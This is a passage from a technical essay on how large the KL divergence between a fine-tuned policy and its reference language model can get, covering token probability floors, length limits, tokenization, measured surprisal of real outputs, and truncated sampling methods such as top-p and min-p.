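Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, prove a bound of this kind in two steps. They first show that if the absolute values of $m$ logits sum to at most $c$, softmax gives each of them a probability of at least $1/(m e^{2c})$. They then bound $c$ by adding up the lengths of all the output vectors, on the assumption that normalization keeps each hidden state within length 1. If the lengths sum to at most $B_U$ and the temperature is τ, every token has a probability of at least

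$$\frac{1}{V e^{2B_U/\tau}},$$

and hence a surprisal of at most $\log V + 2B_U/\tau$.

The result confirms that an ordinary softmax model has a token floor, but the numerical estimate is very loose because $B_U$ adds up the lengths of all the output vectors, although each logit depends on only one. With 256,128 vectors of length 1, the bound is about 512,000 nats per token. The first step of the proof uses the sum only to show that no single logit is larger than $c$, so the length of the longest vector could replace it. Under the same assumption about the hidden state, that gives 14.5 nats. However, the assumed hidden-state length is too small for standard normalization layers, whose outputs have a length near $\sqrt{d}$, and correcting it gives the earlier bound with $W$ and $\rho$.

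The table compares these limits for a vocabulary of 256,128 tokens.

| Limit on the logits | Largest possible gap | Bound on token surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| All logits equal (uniform reference) | 0 | 12.5 |
| Between 0 and 23 | 23 | 35.5 |
| Between −30 and 30 | 60 | 72.5 |
| Between −30 and 30, then temperature 0.7 | 85.7 | 98.2 |
| No cap, width 2,304, gains and vector lengths of 1 | 96 | 108.5 |

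A norm bound is even harder to reach than a cap, because one output vector would have to point exactly opposite to the hidden state and all the others exactly along it. If the others were also equally long, they would be identical, and the model would always give those 256,127 tokens the same probability.

### From one token to a whole output

The maximum surprisal of a whole output is at least $\log N$, where $N$ is the number of possible outputs, as the previous section showed. With a length limit of $T$ tokens, almost all possible outputs are $T$ tokens long, because each extra position multiplies their number by nearly $V$, the vocabulary size. $\log N$ is therefore very close to $T \log V$.

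The toy reference, with its three tokens and limit of two, has seven possible outputs: one that stops immediately, two that stop after one word, and four that the limit cuts off. If all seven were equally likely, each would have a surprisal of log 7, or 1.95 nats. The output "no yes" has a surprisal of 4.50 nats, more than twice that.

The upper limit follows from the token floor. No token costs more than log(1/η), and there are at most T tokens, so

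$$T \log V \;\lesssim\; \text{KL ceiling} \;\le\; T \log\frac{1}{\eta}.$$

For a model with Gemma 2's vocabulary and cap, the limits are as follows.

| Length limit (tokens) | Ceiling is at least about (nats) | Ceiling is at most about (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,245 | 7,245 |
| 1,000 | 12,450 | 72,450 |
| 8,192 | 102,000 | 594,000 |
| 131,072 | 1,630,000 | 9,500,000 |

Gemma 2's context window is 8,192 tokens. The last row uses 131,072 tokens, the window size in the 34-layer Gemma 3 configuration. The window has to hold both the prompt and the output, so a prompt leaves slightly less room for the output than these rows assume.

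Even the smallest number in the table is far above the KL values in reward-training experiments. For example, Ziegler and colleagues set a target of 8 nats for 24-token outputs, while the maximum KL for that length and GPT-2's vocabulary is at least about 260 nats.

The two limits differ by a factor of almost six, and finding the exact ceiling would mean searching through about $V^T$ outputs. A calculation that needs far less computation can raise the lower limit. It runs the reference one step at a time and always appends the least likely token, excluding the end-of-sequence token so that the output doesn't stop early. The ceiling is at least as high as the surprisal of any output, so the surprisal of this one is a lower limit. It may be below the ceiling, because a slightly less surprising token early on may lead to a context in which the following tokens are more surprising, just as decoding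 at temperature 0 can miss the most likely output.

The surprisal here also depends on how confident the reference is. If the reference gave its most likely token a probability of 0.9 at every step of that procedure, each step would add at least 14.8 nats, for a total of at least 1,476 over 100 tokens. But the procedure produces gibberish, and we would have to measure how confident a model remains after a long run of it.

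Training data provides very little direct evidence about such text. Zekri and colleagues calculate that GPT-3 defines about 10⁹⁶³² next-token probabilities, one for each possible next token after each full context. GPT-3 was trained on about 5 × 10¹¹ tokens, so the probabilities of nearly all outputs are by-products of how the network generalizes.

The same paper gives another view of the ceiling, although it doesn't use that term. It treats a language model as a Markov chain, a process that moves at random between states, where each state is the text in the context window. Once the window is full, each step appends a token and drops the oldest. If the window holds K tokens, K steps replace the whole text, and only one path leads from a given old text to a given new one. The probability of that path is the product of K next-token probabilities, just as the probability of an output is the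 product of its next-token probabilities.

Zekri and colleagues write ε for the smallest such probability over all pairs of old and new texts. For outputs of exactly K tokens, the negative log of ε is therefore the highest KL ceiling across all full windows. They need ε to bound the remaining influence of the first text on the chain, and this bound shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ε every K steps.

In a tiny model with a vocabulary of two tokens and a context window of three, the chain settles into its long-run behavior after about 30 steps at temperature 2 and about 300 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.2, it has not settled after a million steps. Lower temperatures make the rarest texts rarer, which lowers ε and raises the ceiling on surprisal.

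### Can a reference reach the upper limit?

Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, construct a reference that does. They study how much reinforcement learning can improve a model that almost never answers correctly on tasks where a program can check the answer. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) is a widely used algorithm for this training.

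Their construction starts from a prompt and a set of correct answers, each T tokens long. At every step along a correct answer, the reference gives the next correct token exactly the floor probability η and spreads the remaining probability over other tokens, so at least one token at each step has to lead away from the correct answers. Each correct answer then has probability $\eta^T$ and surprisal $T\log(1/\eta)$, which is the upper limit.

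Suppose η is one in a million and the only correct answer has 20 tokens. The answer's probability under the reference is 10⁻¹²⁰, and a policy that always gives it has a KL of 276 nats. With a thousand correct answers, a policy that gives them all equally often has a KL of 269 nats, because the reference assigns the whole set a thousand times more probability.

The construction proves that such a reference exists, so a floor on token probabilities can't by itself keep correct answers from becoming exponentially rare as they get longer. It doesn't show that references behave this way in practice. A reference that gave correct tokens the lowest allowed probability at every step would predict them worse than a uniform reference, under which each token has surprisal log V.

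Ni and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty coefficient β has to shrink roughly in proportion to $1/T$ for training to help, if a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and the correct answers have an average probability of $\eta^T$. In the example with a single correct answer, moving the policy onto that answer adds a penalty of 276β and raises the reward by at most 1, so it helps only if β is below about 1/276.

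Their own benchmark runs used a β of 0.005, for which the break-even point is about 200 nats. With a vocabulary of 256,128, a uniform reference reaches that surprisal in 17 tokens, and the Gemma 2 floor would allow it in three. But the runs drew eight samples per prompt, which will practically never include an answer with a probability of $e^{-200}$. Training would have no correct answer to reinforce, regardless of the penalty.

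### Without a length limit

Both limits grow with T, and without a length limit, surprisal has no upper bound. Every finite output still has a finite surprisal, since it is a sum of finitely many token surprisals. But there are infinitely many outputs and their probabilities add up to at most 1, so only finitely many can have a probability at or above any given positive value, and the rest fall below it.

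A deterministic policy that gives a finite output therefore always has a finite KL, but for any such policy there is another with a higher one. Policies that vary their outputs can go further and have an infinite KL, even when the reference gives every one of their outputs positive probability. Pick a sequence of outputs whose surprisals are at least 1, 2, 3 nats and so on, and let the policy give the $k$-th one with a probability proportional to $1/k^2$. The average surprisal is then at least proportional to

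$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{4} + \cdots,$$

which grows without limit. The policy's entropy is only about 1.6 nats, so subtracting it changes nothing.

A deterministic policy that never picks the end-of-sequence token produces an endless sequence. The capped reference gives that sequence probability zero, so the policy's KL is infinite. Plain sampling from the capped reference eventually stops, because the end-of-sequence token has at least the floor probability η at each step, although the average length could in principle be as high as 1/η, or about 3 × 10³¹ tokens for Gemma 2. In practice, software stops generation at some length, and the KL ceiling for that length applies.

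### One text, many encodings

These limits all apply to token sequences, and several token sequences can spell the same text. A four-letter word such as "cats" can be split in eight ways, from one piece to four, if the vocabulary contains all the pieces. *Gemma 2* describes a tokenizer (the program that turns text into tokens) that can also fall back on single bytes, so even a word with its own token has a longer encoding. The tokenizer normally produces only one of these encodings, but a model that generates text token by token can produce any of them.

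In an invented example, the reference continues a sentence with "cats" as a single token with probability 0.01, as "cat" and "s" with probability 0.0001, and as "c" and "ats" with probability 0.000001. The text "cats" then has a total probability of 0.010101, or 4.60 nats of surprisal. A policy produces the same text with any of these tokenizations, but its KL is 4.61 nats if it always uses the single token, 9.21 nats if it always uses "cat" and "s", and 13.8 nats if it always uses "c" and "ats".

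The chain rule shows that token-level KL can never be lower than text-level KL. A token sequence determines its text, so producing tokens amounts to producing a text and then one of its encodings. Hence

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{tokens}} = \mathrm{KL}_{\text{text}} + \text{average KL between encodings of the same text}.$$

The last term can't be negative. It is zero only if the policy chooses among the encodings of each text in the same proportions as the reference. For a deterministic policy, it equals the negative log of the chosen encoding's share of the text's total probability. In the example, the single token has 99 percent of that total and adds 0.01 nats, while the encoding "c" and "ats" adds 9.2 nats.

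A reward program that reads only the finished text gives the same score to every encoding of that text. Without a KL penalty, the reward doesn't discourage unusual encodings, so the policy can drift toward them, which raises the KL even when the text stays the same.

Invisible tokens have a similar effect. The versions of Gemma 2 trained for conversation end a reply with two control tokens, one that closes the turn and one that ends the sequence, whereas the first Gemma models used only the second. If the software hides control tokens, a reply without the turn-closing token looks the same on the screen, but it can have a much higher surprisal under a reference that almost always closes the turn first.

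## How surprising real outputs are

For a reference with Gemma 2's vocabulary, the KL ceiling for 100-token outputs is at least about 1,245 nats, and the logit cap allows up to 7,245. In the measurements below, 100 tokens of readable text have a much lower KL, between about 20 and 370 nats. An empty output can have a KL of less than 8 nats.

Studies usually report perplexity, or a similar quantity, instead of surprisal. The natural log of perplexity is the average surprisal in nats per token, so a perplexity of 10 is 2.30 nats per token, or 230 nats for 100 tokens. Each figure applies only to the model that scored the text, because another model may assign the same sentence a much higher or lower probability.

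### Text the reference would write itself

If a policy always repeats one output drawn from the reference, its KL is, on average, the reference's entropy. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured this entropy for open models, mainly from Meta's Llama family, and reported it as a branching factor, the exponential of the entropy in nats per token. A branching factor of 4 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it chose among four equally likely tokens at each step.

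As a sampled output gets longer, its surprisal per token approaches the average next-token entropy along that output. Each token's surprisal can be above or below the entropy of the distribution it was sampled from, but the difference is zero on average, whatever tokens came before, so the differences largely cancel over many tokens. Yang and colleagues prove this convergence, and their plots for Llama-3-8B-Instruct show it.

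Base models, which are trained only to predict text, are much less predictable than models trained to be assistants. Near the start of an output, the branching factor can be about 12 for a base model and 1.2 for its assistant version (2.48 and 0.18 nats per token). Over whole outputs, the branching factors typically differ by a factor of two to five, or 0.7 to 1.6 nats per token. That difference adds up to 70 to 160 nats over 100 tokens, so it matters a lot whether the reference is the base model or the assistant version.

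Reward training usually starts from a model that has already been trained on example responses, a step called supervised fine-tuning. In one publicly released series of models, Yang and colleagues found a branching factor on story writing of 4.05 for the base model and 2.35 after supervised fine-tuning. DPO and PPO, two common methods of training on human preferences, each lowered it to 2.17. The corresponding entropies are 1.40, 0.85 and 0.77 nats per token. With the fine-tuned model as reference, a policy that always outputs the same typical 100-token story would have a KL of about 85 nats.

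That figure is approximate for three reasons:

- The study used top-p sampling, which here keeps the likeliest tokens that together have at least 90 percent of the probability and rescales them to total 1. Under the full softmax, each sampled token has up to 0.105 nats more surprisal, which adds at most 11 nats over 100 tokens.
- The stories could run to 1,024 tokens. The branching factor usually falls as a text goes on, so the first 100 tokens cost more than the average suggests.
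- The reported branching factors are averages over prompts. The log of an average is never below the average of the logs, so the conversion to nats errs on the high side.

The branching factor falls over the course of an output even when the prompt is a string of random tokens, so the decline doesn't require meaningful text. Yang and colleagues also replaced the start of the context with random tokens and let the models continue. The branching factor jumped at the switch, then fell again as the models added text.

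Random context makes a model less confident. If always appending the least likely token, as in the previous section, has the same effect, the minimum surprisal per step would fall from the 14.8 nats calculated for a confident reference toward 12.45. This evidence is indirect because random tokens are not the least likely ones.

The surprisal of a reply may also be concentrated in its opening words. Yang and colleagues had the base model Llama-3-70B write responses, and inserted one word from the smaller assistant model Llama-3-8B-Instruct whenever the base model's most likely next token had a low probability. Most insertions came early, and the branching factor then dropped quickly. Under a base reference, the start of an assistant's reply can therefore be improbable even if the rest is predictable.

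Reasoning text has the lowest surprisal per token. On science and mathematics questions, sampled at a temperature of 0.6, branching factors ranged from 1.35 for the base model Llama-3.1-8B to 1.23 for two models trained to write long chains of reasoning. These correspond to 0.300 and 0.207 nats per token when the reference also runs at 0.6. The total can still be large for a long solution. At 0.207 nats per token, a policy that always gave the same 5,000-token solution would have a KL divergence of about 1,035 nats, even though the solution is typical of what the reference writes.

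Greedy decoding (temperature 0) produces even less surprising outputs. The most likely token's surprisal can't exceed the entropy of the next-token distribution, because entropy is the average surprisal over all tokens and this token has the lowest. It is usually well below the entropy. If only two tokens are possible and the entropy is 0.18 nats, the likelier one has a probability of about 0.955 and a surprisal of 0.05 nats. The published entropies come from sampled text, so an exact figure for greedy decoding would require measuring along the greedy output.

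### Text from datasets

Ni and colleagues also report the perplexity of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on four datasets.

| Dataset | Subject | Perplexity | Nats per token (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | Competition mathematics | 2.56 | 0.94 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 16.19 | 2.78 |
| MedMCQA | Medical exam questions | 17.63 | 2.87 |
| PharmDB | Drugs and their interactions | 41.35 | 3.72 |

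By these figures, 100 tokens have a total surprisal of between 94 and 372 nats. The paper doesn't specify whether the model scored the questions, the answers or both. The surprisal of an output counts only the answer's tokens, given the question, and a multiple-choice answer could be far more predictable than the question before it. The figures are therefore better evidence about text on these subjects than about outputs.

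Ni and colleagues included the perplexities to explain why reinforcement learning helped more on some datasets than others. Accuracy rose by 31.2 percentage points on Math, 23.7 on CommonsenseQA, 10.5 on MedMCQA and 5.2 on PharmDB, with smaller gains on datasets with higher perplexity. This fits their view that the training mostly amplifies outputs that are already likely under the model, but four datasets and one model are weak evidence for it.

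The context given to the scoring model can change surprisal a lot. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) translated Chinese news into English with a small translation model, then had Llama-2-7B score the translations without the Chinese originals. Perplexities ranged from 20.5 to 33.8, or 3.0 to 3.5 nats per token. The translation model, which had the original, gave one complete 16-token translation a surprisal of 10.24 nats, or 0.64 per token. Some of this gap comes from using a different model and some from choosing the translations by searching for probable text, but a translation is bound to be easier to predict when the model has the original.

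### Empty and very short outputs

The least surprising output is often no text at all. An empty output consists only of the end-of-sequence token, so its total surprisal is that of a single token. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) found that this is common in machine translation. They wrote a search program that was guaranteed to find a model's most likely translation. Because extending an output always adds surprisal, the program can drop an unfinished translation once it has more surprisal than the best finished one.

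A translation model's most likely output was empty for 51.8 percent of 2,169 English sentences to be translated into German, and for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens. The usual decoding method, beam search, extends a handful of promising translations in parallel. It never returned an empty translation in the main comparison, because it missed the most likely output in more than half of all cases.

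Yoshida and colleagues later extended exact search to models with seven billion parameters. They ran it on 1,000 instructions with LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, and with Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions.

| Model | Most likely output is empty | Mean probability of the empty output | Surprisal at that probability (nats, calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 70.7% of prompts | 0.00011 | 9.1 |
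| Alpaca | 16% | 0.000018 | 10.9 |
| Guanaco | 7.7% | 0.0000025 | 12.9 |

Even the most likely output is therefore very rare. LLaMA gives an empty response about once in 9,000 samples, but for 70.7 percent of these prompts, every other response is rarer. On those prompts, a policy that always gave the empty response would have a lower KL divergence from LLaMA than one that always gave any other single response.

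Stahlberg and Byrne took their result as evidence of a serious flaw in the models. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020) traces part of the flaw to label smoothing, a training technique that shifts a little of the target probability from the correct token to all the others. This makes translations of normal length less probable and the empty one more probable.

Yoshida and colleagues argue that even a perfect model would give some bad texts a far higher probability than any single good one. Suppose that a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, but one training example in a trillion is one of ten bad texts, such as an empty one. A model that learned these frequencies exactly would give each bad text a probability of 10⁻¹³, or 29.9 nats of surprisal, while each good abstract would have 69.3 nats. Sampling would still almost never produce a bad text, because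 the good abstracts together have nearly all the probability.

Under this explanation, the most likely output should be empty mainly when a prompt has many possible answers. Alpaca and Guanaco fit that pattern, but LLaMA, the base model, fits it less well. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), a thesis that covers the same experiments, reports that LLaMA's most likely output was empty even for some prompts where its sampled responses were fairly predictable. Variety among good answers therefore can't fully explain LLaMA's empty outputs.

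Short outputs aren't always cheaper than long ones. For a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, the translation model in Yoshida and colleagues' study gave these surprisals to the most likely translation of each length:

| Translation | Tokens | Surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | – | 7.91 |
| "Four people died" | 4 | 9.22 |
| "A bomb blast in Thailand killed four people." | 10 | 10.63 |
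| "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people." | 12 | 9.60 |

The 12-token version has a nat less surprisal than the 10-token one. This doesn't contradict the rule that every added token adds surprisal, because neither sentence is the beginning of the other. Stopping too soon can also raise the total, because the reference gives the end-of-sequence token a low probability when the text is unfinished. In another example, a translation that ended after "It does not" had a surprisal of 16.70 nats over 12 tokens, while the version that continued to "It does not help improve the situation" had 10.24 nats over 16.

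### Repeated text

Long outputs can also have low surprisal if they repeat themselves. Once a phrase has appeared several times, another copy becomes likely, and each copy adds less surprisal than the one before. As a hypothetical example, if a ten-token phrase adds 30 nats the first time and each repetition adds half as much as the last, ten copies make a 100-token output with a surprisal of 59.9 nats, and no number of further copies would bring the total above 60. In a real model, the surprisal of each copy would probably level off above zero, so the total would keep growing slowly.

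Text copied from the prompt can also have low surprisal per token, because the model has already seen the words. Yoshida and colleagues found that when LLaMA's most likely output wasn't empty, it often repeated the prompt. Since the search was exact, such a copy must have had a lower surprisal than the empty output for the same prompt. If the empty output had a surprisal of 9.1 nats, a 50-token copy would average less than about 0.18 nats per token, which is below all the figures for sampled text above.

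They also describe a hypothetical translation model that copies its input once in a billion times. The copy has a surprisal of 20.7 nats whether the input is ten tokens long or a thousand, while the surprisal of a proper translation grows with length. For long enough inputs, the copy is therefore more probable than a proper translation.

Some of the worst outputs a policy can learn under reward training are among those with the lowest KL divergence from the reference. If a faulty reward model gives a high score to one sentence repeated many times, a policy can collapse onto that text and end up with a lower KL than a policy that always produces a well-written story of the same length, because the reference assigns the repeated text a higher probability.

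### Under-trained tokens and random strings

Some tokens are so improbable that even repetition hardly raises their probability. Developers usually build the vocabulary before they train the model, often from different text, so it can contain tokens that rarely or never appear in the training data. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp" with a leading space, which is a single token in the vocabulary introduced with GPT-2. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) presents a way to find such tokens automatically.

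The method is based on how training affects a token that is never the correct next token. Each training step pushes the token's output vector away from the directions the model uses for tokens that do occur. All unused tokens receive much the same push, so their vectors end up pointing in a similar direction, and the model can give them all very low logits. This is close to what the bound for uncapped models requires, which is an output vector that points away from the hidden state.

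Land and Bartolo ranked each model's tokens by indicators of this kind and tested the most suspicious 2 percent with repetitive prompts that make a normal token very likely to come next. They counted a token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1 percent on every prompt. Such tokens usually made up 0.1 to 1 percent of the vocabulary. Land and Bartolo confirmed 67 in the largest GPT-2 model, 556 in Llama-3-8B and 3,161 in the first version of Gemma 2B.

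A token with a probability below 1 percent has a surprisal above 4.6 nats, even in contexts chosen to make it likely. Its surprisal in ordinary text is probably much higher, but the test wasn't designed to measure that. In an extreme case, the start-of-text marker in AI21's Jamba model had a highest probability of about 10⁻⁸ in any test, a surprisal of 18.4 nats. The marker was clearly in the training data. Its probability is likely so low because it appears only at the beginning of the input, so the model never has to predict it.

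Unreadable strings can also come from a search program that changes tokens one by one to raise a score. If the search ignores the reference's probabilities, tokens drawn uniformly at random are a natural comparison. Their average surprisal is

$$\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v} s(v) = \log V + \mathrm{KL}(\text{uniform} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \ge \log V,$$

where V is the vocabulary size and the KL is between next-token distributions. Llama 3 has 128,256 tokens, so random tokens cost at least 11.8 nats each on average, and 100 of them at least 1,176. The minimum doesn't carry over to a string found by search, which may happen to contain tokens that the reference expects.

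### The KL of a policy stuck on 100 tokens

The third column of the table below gives reported measurements, and the last two columns are calculated from them. The exceptions are the repeated phrase, which uses the invented numbers above, and the random tokens, whose surprisal depends only on vocabulary size. The table includes the empty output for comparison, although it has only one token. For the under-trained token, the calculation assumes that the probability stays below 1 percent throughout the run of 100. For Jamba's marker, it assumes that every copy has the highest probability seen in testing.

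| Output | Scoring model | Reported measurement | Nats per token | KL for 100 tokens (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | LLaMA-7B | Mean probability 0.00011 | 9.1 | 9.1 (one token) |
| Typical reasoning text | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B at temperature 0.6 | Branching factor 1.23 | 0.21 | 21 |
| Ten-token phrase, ten times | None (invented) | None | 0.60 | 60 |
| Typical story | Model after supervised fine-tuning | Branching factor 2.35 | 0.85 | 85 |
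| Mathematics dataset | Qwen2.5-7B | Perplexity 2.56 | 0.94 | 94 |
| Typical story | Base model | Branching factor 4.05 | 1.40 | 140 |
| Everyday-knowledge dataset | Qwen2.5-7B | Perplexity 16.19 | 2.78 | 278 |
| Drug dataset | Qwen2.5-7B | Perplexity 41.35 | 3.72 | 372 |
| One under-trained token, repeated | Any model in which the token was confirmed | Probability below 0.01 | Over 4.6 | Over 460 |
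| Random tokens | Any model with Llama 3's vocabulary | None | At least 11.8 on average | At least 1,176 on average |
| Start-of-text marker, repeated | Jamba | Highest probability about 10⁻⁸ | 18.4 | 1,842 |

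## Truncated sampling and infinite KL

All the outputs in that table have a finite KL, even a hundred copies of a marker that Jamba almost never produces, because softmax gives every token a nonzero probability. Generation software often removes unlikely tokens before sampling the next token. If the reference is this truncated distribution, a policy that outputs even one of the removed tokens has an infinite KL.

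### The support condition

KL(π‖π_ref) is infinite whenever the policy gives positive probability to an output that the reference gives zero. That output's term in the sum is infinite even if the policy produces it only once in a billion samples. If the number of possible outputs is finite, this is the only way the KL can be infinite, because every term is finite when the policy's support lies inside the reference's.

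A full softmax reference satisfies this condition for every policy with a length limit, because it gives every token at least the token floor. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) calls this property a drawback, because even unrealistic continuations always get some probability.

Training also pushes models to spread probability widely. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, point out that the training loss on an observed word is its surprisal, which approaches infinity as the model's probability for that word approaches zero. A model therefore does better on new text if it gives every word some probability. They describe a language model as a mixture of the true distribution of text and a nearly uniform one that covers everything else. Older models that counted short word sequences needed explicit smoothing, because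 any phrase missing from the counts would have made their perplexity infinite.

Giving unlikely tokens some probability helps a language model predict text but makes the text it generates worse. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) attribute incoherent samples to a tail of tens of thousands of tokens that are each unlikely but together come up too often. Truncated sampling cuts off this tail.

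### Top-k, top-p, min-p and epsilon sampling

At each step, truncated sampling selects an allowed set $A$ of tokens, adds up their probabilities to get the kept mass $Z$, and rescales:

$$\pi_{\text{trunc}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})/Z & \text{if } v \in A, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

*Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) gives the common methods this shared form, in which they differ only in the condition a token has to meet:

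- **Top-k** keeps the $k$ most likely tokens.
- **Top-p**, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$.
- **Min-p** keeps every token whose probability is at least a fraction $m$ of the most likely token's. Minh, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, recommend values of $m$ between 0.05 and 0.1.
- **Epsilon sampling** keeps every token whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold ε, for example 0.0003.

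Truncation makes the surprisal of excluded tokens infinite and lowers the surprisal of retained tokens. An example from Minh and colleagues shows both effects. The text so far describes a rainbow as the result of "the refraction, reflection, and dispersion of", and the model runs at a temperature of 3. The probabilities in the table are theirs, and the surprisals are calculated from them. The min-p figures use $m = 0.1$.

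| Next token | Probability, full softmax | Surprisal, full softmax | Surprisal, top-p at 0.9 | Surprisal, min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| light | 34.4% | 1.07 | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| sunlight | 8.1% | 2.51 | 2.41 | 1.66 |
| water | 3.4% | 3.38 | 3.27 | infinite |
| sunshine | 2.9% | 3.54 | 3.44 | infinite |

Every retained token gets the same discount, log(1/Z). Here min-p keeps 42.5 percent of the probability, so the discount is 0.86 nats. For a whole output that survives truncation, the discounts add up:

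$$s_{\text{trunc}}(y) = s(y) - \sum_{t} \log \frac{1}{Z_t}.$$

A policy that always gives this output has a KL of $s_{\text{trunc}}(y)$ from the truncated reference. If a policy has several outputs and all of them are allowed, truncating the reference lowers the KL by the sum's average over those outputs.

With top-p, the kept mass is at least $p$, so renormalizing lowers the KL by at most $\log(1/p)$ per token. At $p = 0.95$ that is 0.051 nats per token, or about 5 nats over 100 tokens. Top-k has no such limit, and Holtzman and colleagues note that its kept mass can vary wildly from one step to the next.

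### How much text truncation excludes

Top-k sampling with $k = 50$ keeps only about one in 10³⁰⁰ of the 100-token sequences that GPT-2's vocabulary allows. Most of the excluded sequences are gibberish, so this count overstates the effect on readable text.

Readable text is also likely to be excluded. With top-p at 0.95, up to 5 percent of the probability falls outside the allowed set at each step. If the average is 3 percent, a 100-token output sampled from the full softmax has only about a 5 percent chance of having every token in the allowed set. The fully sampled reference therefore has infinite KL from its own truncated version, even though both use the same weights.

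Some of the excluded continuations are ordinary. Hewitt and colleagues found that when a document starts with "Donald", GPT-2 Large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96. Top-p at 0.95 then keeps nothing else, so a policy that opens an article with "Donald Duck" has infinite KL. After "My name", GPT-2 also gives "is" a probability of 0.96, so top-p at 0.95 discards "was".

Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, prove that if a model never underestimates any token's log-probability by more than δ, a probability threshold of $1 - e^{-\delta}$ guarantees that every surviving token could really occur next. For a threshold of 0.0003 to give this guarantee, δ has to be about 0.0003 nats or less, and no trained model is likely to be that accurate for every token. They also note that thresholds necessarily discard some tokens that occur in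 real text. An infinite KL from a truncated reference is therefore weak evidence that an output is bad.

Top-k, top-p and min-p always keep the most likely token, so temperature-zero decoding stays within the allowed set. Epsilon sampling also keeps it unless no token exceeds the threshold, in which case the program needs a fallback. Typical decoding favors tokens whose surprisal is close to the entropy of the next-token distribution, so it can exclude the most likely token. A policy that always picks the most likely token can then have infinite KL from the truncated reference.

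### The largest finite KL

Truncation lowers the upper limit on KL for policies that stay within the allowed outputs, by an amount that depends on the truncation rule.

Epsilon sampling has the simplest bound. A retained token had a probability above ε before rescaling, and rescaling cannot lower it, so its surprisal is at most log(1/ε). At ε = 0.0003, the bound is 8.1 nats, whatever the vocabulary size.

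Min-p relates the threshold to the most likely token, which has a probability of at least $1/V$ in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. A retained token therefore has a probability of at least $m/V$, and

$$s_{\text{trunc}}(v) \le \log\frac{V}{m}.$$

If min-p with threshold $m$ keeps $K$ tokens, none of them is more than $1/m$ times as likely as another, so their surprisals are at most $\log(K/m)$. With $m = 0.1$, this limit is 3.0 nats for two retained tokens and 14.8 nats for a full vocabulary of 256,128 tokens. A token can only come close to 14.8 nats when the reference is almost uniform.

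For top-p, suppose that the least likely retained token has probability $q$ before rescaling. Without this token, the retained tokens add up to less than $p$. It and all the tokens below it therefore hold more than $1 - p$ between them. There are at most $V$ such tokens and none has a probability above $q$, so $Vq > 1 - p$. Hence

$$s_{\text{trunc}}(v) < \log\frac{V}{1-p},$$

which is 15.4 nats for the same vocabulary and $p = 0.95$. A reference can come very close to this. Suppose its favorite token has a probability just below 0.95 and all the others share the rest equally. Top-p then has to admit one more token to reach 0.95, and that token has a probability of about 0.0000002.

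Top-k gives no comparable bound because it depends only on rank. If the reference puts almost all its probability on one token, the second most likely token can be as improbable as the logits allow, and top-k with $k = 2$ still keeps it. Gemma 2's logit cap allows two logits to differ by up to 60, so a token retained by top-k can have a surprisal of up to about $60 + \log k$.

| Truncation | Upper bound per token | Setting | Nats per token | Nats for 100 tokens |
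|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon | log(1/ε) | ε = 0.0003 | 8.1 | 811 |
| Min-p | log(V/m) | m = 0.1 | 14.8 | 1,476 |
| Top-p | log(V/(1−p)) | p = 0.95 | 15.4 | 1,545 |
| Top-k with Gemma 2's cap | 60 + log k | k = 50 | 63.9 | 6,391 |
| None, with Gemma 2's cap | 60 + log V | – | 72.5 | 7,245 |

The last column multiplies the per-token bound by 100, so the true ceiling for a given reference may be much lower. For epsilon sampling, even this upper bound is below 1,245 nats, the lowest possible ceiling for a full softmax with this vocabulary.

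Hewitt and colleagues also propose eta sampling, which lowers the threshold when many continuations are plausible. The threshold is the smaller of ε and $\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,e^{-h}$, where $h$ is the entropy of the next-token distribution. Since $h$ is at most log V, the bound on a retained token is $\log(V/\sqrt{\varepsilon})$ whenever that exceeds log(1/ε). For their suggested ε of about 0.0009, the bound is 16.0 nats, slightly higher than for top-p.

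### Temperature

Temperature alone never makes the KL infinite as long as it is above zero, because dividing the logits by a positive number leaves every probability positive. It does change how surprising the unlikely tokens are. At temperature τ,

$$s_\tau(v) = s_\tau(v_{\text{top}}) + \frac{z_{\text{top}} - z_v}{\tau}.$$

*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three tokens whose logits are 3, 2 and 0. The third token's surprisal is 3.35 nats at a temperature of 1, 30 nats at 0.1 and 300 nats at 0.01, while the top token's surprisal shrinks toward zero.

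The temperature-0 limit can be derived from an optimization problem in which the decoder chooses the next-token distribution that maximizes the average logit plus λ times the entropy. The solution is a softmax with temperature λ. When λ = 0, the entropy term vanishes and all the probability goes to the token with the highest logit. A reference decoded at temperature 0 is therefore deterministic, and a policy's KL divergence from it is zero if the policy always gives the same output as the reference and infinite otherwise. Top-k sampling with $k = 1$ has the same effect.

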